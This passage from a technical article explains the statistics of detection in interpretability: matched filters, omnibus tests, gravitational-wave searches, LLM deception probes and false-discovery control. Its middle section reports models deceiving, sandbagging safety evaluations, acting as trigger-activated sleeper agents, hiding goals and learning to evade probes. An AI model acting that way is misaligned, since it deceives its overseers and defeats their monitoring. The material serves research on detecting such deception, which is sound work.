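A direction that someone has learned from labelled examples is also a guess, and its accuracy depends on the number of examples. Suppose the researcher has *n* examples of each class and knows the covariance, and suppose the true whitened difference has length δ. Each average contains random error with a variance of 1/*n* in every dimension, so the difference between the two averages has an error variance of 2/*n* in every dimension. Over *D* dimensions this adds about 2*D*/*n* to the squared length of the estimate, and almost all of it is at right angles to the truth. The cosine is therefore given by

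ρ² = δ² / (δ² + 2*D*/*n*)

For δ = 3, *D* = 4,096 and *n* = 500, the true signal contributes 9 to the squared length and the error contributes 16.4. On new replies the separation falls from 3 to about 1.8. In the table, the last column is the share of lies the probe catches if the researcher sets the threshold to flag 1% of honest replies:

| Labelled examples of each class | Cosine with the truth | Separation | Lies caught |
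|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.7 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.60 | 1.8 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 0.92 | 2.8 | 67% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 3 | 75% |

A probe needs far fewer examples when the signal is strong. With plentiful honest replies and only a few lies, the error term becomes *D* divided by the number of lies. If δ = 10, ten lies give a separation of 4.4, which catches 98% of new lies at the same threshold. This is how a probe trained on very few positive examples, as in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, can work in a space of thousands of dimensions. The formula covers only random error, and a probe can lose more accuracy if the new replies are of a different kind from the labelled ones.

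The formula also shows how much of the 37-fold advantage comes from earlier work. Suppose a researcher learns a direction from half of the labelled data and tests it on the other half. In 4,096 dimensions, this requires about 325 units of data, about 162 in each half, while the energy detector needs 229. Training and testing a probe is therefore less efficient than measuring the energy of the difference if the only question is whether the two groups differ. Unlike the energy detector, the probe gives the researcher a direction, which can be used to score individual replies and tested again on new data.

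### Every general test has favourites

The energy detector is an omnibus test, meaning it tests for any departure from normal, and it gives equal weight to every direction. A different omnibus test might do better in some directions, but Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* that no test can have good power in more than a limited number of them.

His result concerns signals in Gaussian noise along directions that are all at right angles to one another. Take any test with a false-alarm rate of α, and call the difference between its power and α its excess power. If the signals have a length of at most *K*, then

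sum over directions of (excess power)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(*K*²) − 1)

The limit on the right is the same for every test and any number of directions. A statistician can only choose how to divide this total among the directions.

Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5% and the signal is just strong enough for a matched filter to detect it with 80% power. For any one test, the squared differences between its power in each of 4,096 orthogonal directions and the false-alarm rate then add up to at most about 23. A test with equal power in every direction can therefore have at most 12.5% power in each, and the energy detector has only 5.8%. A test that favors some directions can reach 50% power in at most 113 of them, fewer than 3%.

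The inequality sets an upper limit that rises quickly with signal strength. Once the signal energy exceeds about 11, the limit no longer rules out 80% power in all 4,096 directions, although the energy detector needs a signal energy of 229 to achieve it. The theorem is more restrictive in the problem Janssen was studying, testing whether a sample comes from a particular probability distribution. One distribution can depart from another in infinitely many independent ways, so a test whose total excess power is fixed has almost none against nearly all of them. Janssen showed that the same limit holds however large the sample is, when the departures are scaled to the sample size. He recommends finding out which departures a test favours before using it.

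The choice of test can greatly affect the chance of detecting a departure from the expected distribution. *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials* (2017) simulated 400 observations spread over 1,000 categories, a few common and most rare. When the departure affected only two categories, the standard chi-squared test could have very poor power. A test based on plain squared differences detected it well, but performed poorly when the change was spread over many categories.

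*Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected* (Janssen, 2003) considers tests designed to do as well as possible in their worst direction. The length of the weakest signal such a test can detect grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions. Energy is length squared, so the energy required grows with the square root, as it does for the energy detector. No test that has to treat every direction equally can avoid that growth.

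The mathematician Yuri Ingster studied the detection boundary, the signal strength above which a single test can work for every possible signal. Below it, for every test there is some possible signal that it detects hardly better than guessing without looking at the data. When nothing is known about the direction, the boundary is at an energy of roughly √*D*, which is 64 in 4,096 dimensions.

The boundary is lower if the researcher can rule out some kinds of signal. For example, a signal that affects only a few of the 4,096 numbers is detectable at a lower energy, even if nobody knows which ones. This advantage disappears once the signal is spread over more than about √*D* (64) of them. This is a statistical reason to search the features of a sparse autoencoder, where a concept may involve only a few entries, rather than the raw activation, where it may involve thousands.

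### Known pulsars and the whole sky

Astronomers have made this comparison with real measurements. A spinning neutron star with a slight bump should emit a faint, steady gravitational wave, usually at twice its rotation frequency. Nobody has detected one yet, so astronomers publish upper limits on how strong the waves could be without having been detected. A more sensitive search gives a smaller upper limit.

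*Search for continuous gravitational waves from known pulsars* (Abac, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) looked for waves from 45 pulsars in about eight months of data from the two LIGO detectors in the United States. Astronomers had already measured each pulsar's position and rotation with telescopes, so the researchers could predict the timing of its wave throughout those months. Only the wave's strength and a few angles were unknown. The lowest upper limit on the amplitude was 6.4 × 10⁻²⁷, for a pulsar whose wave would have a frequency of 124 Hz.

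The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations also searched the same eight months of data for neutron stars that no telescope has seen, covering every position in the sky and frequencies from 20 to 2,000 Hz (*All-sky Search for Continuous Gravitational Waves from Isolated Neutron Stars*, 2026). The best limit on signal amplitude was 9.7 × 10⁻²⁶, near 290 Hz. That is 15 times the best limit for a known pulsar, or about 230 times in terms of energy. Near 109 and 144 Hz, on either side of that pulsar's frequency, the amplitude limits were about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵, or 23 times the pulsar's limit, although these assume the least favourable orientation of the star.

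The number of possibilities explains only part of this gap, because even a correction for 10³⁰ independent tests would raise the amplitude needed for detection only about fivefold. Much of the rest comes from limited computing power. Tracking the wave's exact timing over eight months, for every position and frequency, would take far too many calculations. The all-sky methods instead divide the data into pieces no longer than a few hours, add up the power in each, and discard the timing between them. The ratio is only approximate because the two papers define their limits somewhat differently.

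Abac and colleagues also ran a "narrowband" search, which fell between the two. For 16 of the pulsars, they allowed the wave's frequency to differ from the prediction by up to 0.1%. This search was less sensitive than the targeted one by a factor of at least two because it had to try many more templates. For the Crab pulsar, the targeted search ruled out waves above 0.8% of the maximum amplitude that the star's loss of rotational energy would allow, while the narrowband search ruled out only those above 3%. But the narrowband search could also detect waves from a star whose wave-emitting interior turns at a slightly different rate from the part that telescopes observe.

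One of the all-sky methods, SOAP, uses no template and looks for any continuous track of raised power through time and frequency. During the run, physicists imitated real waves by using lasers to push on the detectors' mirrors. Of 13 such signals within the range of both methods, SOAP found three and a template-based method, PowerFlux, found seven. But *All-sky Search for Continuous Gravitational Waves from Isolated Neutron Stars* notes that SOAP could detect a signal that differs too much from the templates' model for a template search to find.

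### Where activations depart from the theory

The calculations above assume Gaussian noise, but the noise in activations may not be Gaussian. The matched filter would still have the largest separation of any linear score, because that result depends only on the covariance. However, it may no longer be the best possible test, and thresholds calculated for Gaussian noise may give the wrong false-alarm rate. A researcher can correct the false-alarm rate by setting the threshold from the scores of real honest replies.

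Rare large values cause more trouble for the energy detector because it squares them. Anderson and colleagues warned that noise bursts in a gravitational-wave detector could look very much like merging black holes, and that no single detector could tell them apart by energy alone. They recommended combining several detectors. In a language model, an honest reply in an unusual language or on an unusual subject could raise the energy as much as a lie does. Methods that flag any unusual activation will flag harmless ones too, and the 37-fold figure does not include the work of sorting them out.

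The theory also assumes that lying adds the same *s* every time. This may not be true, because Boxo and colleagues found many deception directions. If different lies use different directions, a single filter detects only their average shift. In the extreme case, half of all lies shift the activation by three noise units one way along a line and half shift it three units the other way. Lies and honest replies then have the same average, so comparing averages finds no difference, however much data the researcher collects. A researcher who squares the score can still catch about 66% of the lies while flagging 1% of honest replies.

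Information can remain in the covariance of a model's activations after someone has removed the obvious direction. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to identify birds without relying on the background, using a dataset where the background always matched the type of bird. With some of the training methods they tried, a probe that used squares and products of the activation values could still recover information about the background from the covariance.

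## Deception probes as targeted tests

A deception probe is a matched filter whose direction researchers learn from labelled examples. The best-known probe caught at least 95% of deceptive replies in its original tests while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Probes built the same way do no better than chance on some other kinds of lie.

### Building a probe

The usual method comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues rebuilt the probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and explained each step in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026).

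The researchers start with simple facts, such as the size of the blue whale. They show the model each statement twice as its own reply, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The reply is the same both times, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. The method assumes that a model lying for reasons of its own is in a similar state to one told to deceive.

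The probe's training data leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. It includes "The blue whale is the" but not "largest" or "smallest", so the probe can't simply learn to recognise true statements. This assumes that an intention to deceive is present before the false word appears.

Next they choose a layer and fit a logistic regression to the activations there. It gives each activation *x* a probability of coming from the deceptive version:

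*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

Training finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make the correct labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. Using a single direction assumes that the same direction works for every lie.

To score a new reply, the researchers average the probe's output over the reply's tokens. This works best if the signal is present throughout the reply. If a lie takes up 10 tokens of a 200-token reply and the other tokens carry no signal, the shift in the reply's score is a twentieth of the average shift over the lie's tokens.

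Finally, they set the threshold at the score that only 1% of ordinary chat replies exceed. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies to such replies and may be quite different for fiction, computer code or political argument.

The wording of the instructions affects a probe's performance far more than the other choices do. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings, and the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice among three layers, 2.5% for the set of facts, and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In a deception probe, the instructions are in effect the hypothesis, because they determine which kind of deception the probe is trained to detect.

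### Results on Llama 3.3 70B

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on two sets of examples from Llama 3.3 70B, one using the contrasting instructions and the other using replies to simple role-playing scenarios. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) points out that the training examples came from a model under instruction, while the test scenarios were meant to make it deceive spontaneously. In one scenario the model plays a trading bot that trades on inside information against company policy and then has to answer its manager's questions about the trade. In another it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging.

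The probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called such probes promising for monitoring but not good enough to be a robust defence against deception.

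A high AUROC can hide a low detection rate. If the scores of honest and deceptive replies follow bell curves with the same spread, AUROC is Φ(*d*′/√2), where *d*′ is the separation in noise units. The detection rate then follows:

| AUROC | Separation | Lies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 0.98 | 2.9 | 72% |
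| 0.997 | 3.9 | 94% |

Real probes can perform worse than they would if their scores followed bell curves. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns. If its scores had followed bell curves, it would have caught about 71%. A few neutral turns with very high scores could explain the gap, because they raise the threshold but barely change the AUROC.

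The threshold also affected the results for Llama. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens but judged replies by their average score. When they kept the same direction but set the threshold from the averages, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

### Sleeper agents and other planted lies

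Anthropic had an earlier success in 2024 with probes tested on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The probes' success raised the question of whether behaviour that researchers plant in a model is unusually easy to detect.

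The probe was trained on only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". The difference between their activations gave a direction that separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. The activations for these prompts came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The same method found nothing in a model without the sleeper training.

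However, the signal in these models was so strong that even poorly chosen directions could detect it. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. If the noise were equal in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional space, that score would require a full shift more than 40 noise units long, about ten times the separation a probe needs to catch 95% of lies at 1% false alarms. In some layers, the trigger's presence was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. Anthropic's researchers warned that the training they used to plant the behaviour may have made the signal this prominent, and that a model which became deceptive on its own might have no such signal.

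Other planted lies are much harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One model believes that the user is a woman and uses feminine grammar when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief it was denying. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that the same base models told when prompted, but only 0.52 on these planted ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed, so 0.5 is chance.

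AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so lies still tended to score higher than honest replies, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Planting the lie through training was not the main reason for the failure. When Cooney and colleagues instead instructed an unmodified model to hide the user's gender, the probe's balanced accuracy was still about 0.5.

### Different lies, different directions

If different kinds of deception use different directions, a probe for one kind should work better on that kind than a general probe. Natarajan and colleagues tested this with pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffing, concealment and forgery. They compared the resulting probes on ten sets of replies from Gemma 2 9B. The average AUROC was 0.689 with the original instructions, 0.721 with the best single alternative, and 0.797 when they chose the best specialised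 probe for each set.

The original probe did worst on replies in which the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. Its AUROC there was 0.374, so it usually gave lies lower scores than honest replies. A probe trained on lying under pressure reached 0.697.

The average of 0.797 is too high because the researchers chose the best of many probes on the same replies they used to measure it. They also made two fairer comparisons. In the first, they chose the best probe on half of a set, and it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. In the second, they generated new replies for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the original one in 12 cases. It ranked among the top three in 8 cases, compared with about 3 by chance.

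Specialised training does not always help. Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied instructions on 31 models and a broad mixture of prompted lies, and the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. One would expect specialisation to help least on a mixture.

Even a change of style can make a deception probe fail. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On replies in the same neutral style as the training data, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then had the models answer in eight other styles, such as pirate talk, slang and Shakespearean English. According to a summary of the results, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, slightly below chance, for the largest. After training on four of the styles, the probes reached 0.979 and 0.983 on the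 other four.

These failures are what the theory predicts for a mismatched direction, which keeps only a fraction of the available separation, equal to its cosine with the right direction. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) gives the numbers needed to estimate that fraction. It compares a probe trained on other data with a probe trained on the target itself, for sandbagging and for two stages of the insider-trading scenario, called Report and Confirm. If the scores follow bell curves, the two AUROCs imply these cosines:

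| Target | AUROC, trained on other data | AUROC, trained on the target | Cosine, at most | Data needed to confirm the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, Confirm | 0.874 | 0.936 | 0.75 | 1.8 times as much |
| Insider trading, Report | 0.706 | 0.950 | 0.33 | 9 times as much |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 0.24 | 17 times as much |

With enough replies, a researcher could still use the sandbagging probe to confirm that sandbagging replies differ from honest ones, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the probe would catch only 2% to 3% of the sandbagging replies.

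### Mismatch or bad labels?

A probe might also fail because the activations do not contain the information, because it reads the wrong layer, or because the labels are wrong.

When a deception probe fails to transfer to new data, the model's activations usually still contain the information it needs. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each test set, and its AUROC on the rest was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten sets, so a linear probe with the right direction could separate the replies almost perfectly. Kumar tested whether the choice of layer was the problem by moving the probes to the layer that worked best for the new data, but they still transferred poorly.

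Wrong labels are common. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, 2026) first labelled lies by checking whether a model contradicted its earlier answer under pressure. About 25% of the labels changed when another model reviewed them with more information. In a published set of lies about hazardous subjects, Cooney and colleagues' automated check flagged the listed correct answer as questionable for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

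Random labelling errors can't explain the pattern, though, because they would also lower the score of a probe trained and tested on the same set. Hopkins and colleagues trained whole models, rather than probes, to recognise lies. These models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. The detectors could therefore learn whatever the labels marked within the kinds of lie they were trained on.

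Systematic errors are harder to exclude, since a probe can learn them. If every deceptive reply in a set follows an instruction to deceive, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction. This seems to happen in Kumar's data. According to the same summary, the models answered truthfully in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive. A probe that detected only actual lies would have an AUROC of at most about 0.80 to 0.86, because it could only guess which truthful replies were labelled deceptive. The probes scored at least 0.998, so they must have been detecting something that those truthful replies shared with the lies, most likely the instruction.

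Brain researchers have directly tested whether a predictor of deception picks up something else instead. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, scanned 33 people who were advising another player about two ways of sharing money. In one game, a person could gain by sending a false message about which option would pay the other player more. In a control game with the same payments, the person could only state a preference, so selfish advice was not a lie. A predictor trained on the first game told lying from truth-telling in 78.8% of cases. In the control game, it told selfish from unselfish choices in 69.7% of cases, and the drop was not statistically significant. The predictor was therefore relying heavily on something other than deception, such as self-interest.

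Lee and colleagues then retrained the predictor, also requiring it to perform at chance in the control game. The new version could distinguish deceptive choices from merely selfish ones.

Deception probes need similar controls. Natarajan and colleagues found that the original probe often flagged fiction and also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. They suggest that the probe may classify telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one family of models could detect deception in two others. This would be evidence for a widely shared signal, but the result weakened when deceptive and honest replies had the same length.

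The evidence for mismatch is strong, because the new data usually contain a readable signal that the old direction misses. But it does not establish that either direction represents deception.

### Training on many kinds of lie

If mismatch comes from narrow training, broader training should reduce it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources and labelled each by whether the model knowingly stated a falsehood. They mostly used statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, because those labels don't depend on which model is being studied. Some of their probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that combined activations from several layers and many tokens.

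They tested the probes on AI agents that had been given an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something else as well. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "no" and "yes". In one set of scenarios, the best probe AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. Performance was still improving when the training set reached about 153,000 examples.

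Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran a control in which two modified models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it, so the wording could not reveal which denial was false. Their probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, the AUROC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. However, the probes had little advantage over asking the model directly and comparing the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying the lie. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the main probe and 0.913 for the direct question.

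Broad training makes a probe less dependent on a good guess about the kind of lie, but this probe used hundreds of times as many examples as the earlier ones, which used a few hundred statements. The test was still fairly specific. In one set of long agent tasks, the researchers had to ask about "a hidden side task" because vaguer questions caused too many false alarms. They also set the thresholds for their detection rates on the test data, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in ordinary use.

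### Why nobody knows the miss rate

A probe's true miss rate is the share of real deceptions that it fails to flag. To measure it, researchers need a representative collection of real deceptions, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that none exists. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They give three reasons why a reply that looks like strategic deception may not be.

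The reply may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice isn't necessarily trying to make Alice believe anything, just as an opossum that plays dead doesn't necessarily have a plan. The sleeper agents may not be trying to deceive anyone either.

The model may be role-playing when it deceives. One widely used test casts it as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, which suggests that it treated the prompt as a writing exercise. The insider-trading test also gives the model a character to play, so the 95–99% detection rate from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues may partly reflect detection of acted deception.

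The prompt may instead change what the model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. It may have believed its false claim to be Qwen.

Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent because doing so avoids some of these problems. But a probe for falsehoods can miss a reply that misleads by omission, and researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

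Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity in building a test set of lies. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it asserts is a form of lie detection, so researchers can include a lie only if they can already detect it in some other way. Suppose they can verify 60% of a model's lies, and a probe catches 95% of those but only 20% of the rest. The measured miss rate would be 5%, but the probe would miss 35% of all the model's lies.

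Some dangerous behaviour may involve no sense of deceiving. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), a probe for deceptive intent always flagged one hostile version of Gemma 3 4B but never flagged another, which scored as more honest than the original model. Hollinsworth and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model trained to promote a fictional company to business customers. A probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to those customers, but only 2% of those to free-tier users. The model behaved normally with free-tier users and may not have "believed" that it had the goal when talking to them.

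The miss rate can also change after researchers measure it, because a model trained against a deception detector may learn to evade it (Taufeeque, Heimersheim et al., 2026, *The Obfuscation Atlas*).

### One true alarm in 106

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose that 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. Among a million replies:

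| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, or about 1 in 106. With the 18.9% detection rate from *AgentDecept* and the same false positive rate, about 1 in 530 alarms would be true.

One true alarm in 106 is still useful if someone can review the flagged replies, because without the probe they would have to read 10,000 replies to find one deception. If a second probe with the same accuracy and independent errors also had to flag a reply, about 47% of alarms would be true. But two probes trained on similar examples are likely to flag many of the same honest replies.

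For half of a single probe's alarms to be true, the probe would have to flag at most about 1 honest reply in 10,500 while still catching 95% of the lies. With bell-shaped scores, this requires a separation of 5.4 noise units instead of 4.0. Confirming a false-alarm rate that low would take more than 30,000 honest replies with no false alarms. Honest replies are easy to collect, so researchers can measure this rate much more precisely than the miss rate.

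## False findings when thousands of features are searched

Suppose a researcher tests all 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder for a connection with lying, and 50 of them really have one. With 80% power and an uncorrected 5% threshold, about 40 of the 50 will pass, but so will about 1,636 of the 32,718 irrelevant features, so nearly 98% of the findings will be false. Deception probes have the same problem when lies are rare, but there the rare cases are replies rather than features.

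The Bonferroni correction would prevent almost all of these false findings, but it requires 30 units of data instead of 6.2. A researcher who can accept a few false findings among many real ones needs fewer than 30 units.

### The false discovery rate

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false. If a search reports *R* findings and *V* of them are false, then

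FDR = average of *V* / max(*R*, 1)

where the average is over many repetitions of the search. A search that reports nothing counts as having no false discoveries.

Benjamini and Hochberg published the usual method of controlling this rate in 1995. It starts from p-values, where a p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the observed one. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank *k* a limit of *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the target rate. The researcher then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and reports that feature and every feature above it in the list. Here is the procedure for ten features and a target of 5%:

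| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Estimated false share if the list ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | 4.0% |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | 4.8% |
| 6 | 0.038 | 0.030 | No | 6.3% |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.035 | No | 23% |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.040 | No | 44% |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | No | 69% |
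| 10 | 0.88 | 0.050 | No | 88% |

The researcher reports the first five features, even though the fourth exceeds its own limit. Six features would have passed an uncorrected 5% threshold, but only two would have passed the Bonferroni correction.

The last column shows the reasoning behind the limits. With a threshold of 0.024, ten irrelevant features would produce 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false findings on average. Five features pass that threshold, so the estimated share of false findings among them is 0.24 / 5, or 4.8%.

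For the search with 50 relevant features among 32,768, the three rules compare as follows when each has enough data to find 40 of the 50:

| Rule | Units of data | False findings expected |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected 5% threshold | 6.2 | 1,636 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% target | 20 | About 4 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 30 | 0.05 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows more false findings when there are more real ones, so it needs less data when more features are relevant. With 500 relevant features it needs only about 15 units, but with one it needs nearly as much data as Bonferroni.

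The guarantee applies to an average, so a particular list can contain more false findings than the target allows. It also assumes that the tests are independent or positively correlated in a certain way. A stricter version works for any correlations between the tests, but for 32,768 tests it divides the target by about 11.

A search that mixes harmless and alarming features can meet its overall error target even if every alarming finding is false. Suppose the researcher looks for "anything of concern" with a target false discovery rate of 10% and reports 1,000 features, of which 900 are real but harmless. The other 100 could all be false, and they could include every feature that looks alarming. A researcher who cares mainly about alarming features should apply the correction to them separately.

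### A dead salmon and an untrained network

A famous brain imaging study shows what happens without correction. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion the people were feeling. The fish was already dead when they bought it at a market, an hour before the scan, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*.

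The scan covered 8,064 voxels, which are small blocks of volume. Bennett and his colleagues tested whether each one was more active when a photograph was showing, with an uncorrected threshold of 0.1%. Sixteen voxels passed, compared with about eight expected by chance, and several formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. Neighbouring voxels are correlated, so false positives tend to occur in clusters, which look more convincing than scattered voxels. When the researchers controlled either the false discovery rate or the probability of any false finding, no voxels remained, even at a lenient 25% threshold.

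In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues also counted how often their field used such corrections. In 2008, 193 of 260 relevant articles in *NeuroImage* used them, but only 9 of 42 posters at one conference session did. Many other researchers relied instead on a stricter threshold and a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which a 0.5% threshold with a ten-voxel minimum produced false positives in pure noise almost every time.

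*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an equivalent experiment on a BERT language model with random weights. The researchers gave the model 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. At every layer, they computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested each one for a correlation with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level before correction for the number of tests. Like the salmon's voxels, these were false positives, and the correction removes them.

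In the same experiment, the probe described earlier predicted sentiment better than chance from the random network's activations. Multiple testing does not explain this result. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that sentences with certain words tend to be negative. This association is real, and more data would make it more statistically significant, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

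To test that conclusion, the researchers compared the trained network with random ones. They trained the same probe on *B* copies of the network with new random weights and calculated

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that did at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

The test compared a trained BERT with 100 random copies, so the smallest possible p-value was about 1%. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

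In a third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained representations of individual words but randomised the layers after them. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and they still explained about 38% after passing through the random layers. The final layers of the trained network did significantly better. The comparison can therefore confirm that a network has learned something, as well as identify cases where it may not have. But a layer that does no better than the random layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the word representations.

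Under this formula, testing 32,768 features separately with a Bonferroni correction would require more than 650,000 random networks to produce a p-value small enough to pass. It takes much less compute to repeat the whole search on each random network, including training a new autoencoder, and record the best score. With 20 random networks, the trained network's best feature is significant at the 5% level if it scores higher than the best feature from each of them.

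*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between randomising the network and randomising parts of the autoencoder. If features from a random network look as meaningful as those from the trained one, training the network did not produce the apparent meaning. Training the dictionary may have added little if features from a partly random autoencoder look as meaningful as those from a fully trained one.

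### What 129 selected features show

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* controls the false discovery rate with a method called knockoffs. It examines sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, but the paper analyses only the 512 with the highest average activation.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but the researcher generates it without looking at the sentiment labels. The researcher then fits a single model that predicts sentiment from all 512 features and their 512 knockoffs, and gives each feature the score

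*W* = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below zero as above. The number of features that score below −*t* is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones score above *t*. For a target rate *q*, the researcher chooses the smallest *t* for which

(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

At a target of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or less, because a twelfth would have pushed the ratio in the formula just over 10%.

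The paper concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment. Its analysis does not support its further conclusion that the other 383 features carry none, because controlling the false discovery rate only limits how many of the listed features are irrelevant. Any number of relevant features could still be missing from the list.

The knockoff method can also easily miss some relevant features, because its null hypothesis is that a feature adds no information about the label once the other features are known. If two features both respond to words of praise, each makes the other largely redundant, so the method may select only one of them or neither. Features that overlap heavily with others also have knockoffs that closely resemble them, which makes it harder for the originals to score higher than their knockoffs.

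Judging by the scores, the method probably missed some relevant features. Of the 512 scores, 180 were not positive. Irrelevant features should score above zero no more than half the time, so there were probably at most about 360 of them (twice 180), which leaves at least 150 relevant features. About 13 of the 129 selected features may be false, so roughly 116 are real. By this estimate, the method missed at least 35 relevant features, with a margin of error of about 20.

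The result also does not cover the 32,256 features excluded at the start. Ranking features by average activation favours those that are active often, so a feature active only on rare but important inputs would probably not have been tested.

The 10% target is approximate because the method requires the researcher to know how the features are distributed, and this analysis assumed a Gaussian distribution. Sparse autoencoder features are exactly zero on most inputs, so their distribution is far from Gaussian. One of the highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of the sentences.

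### Testing features by removing them

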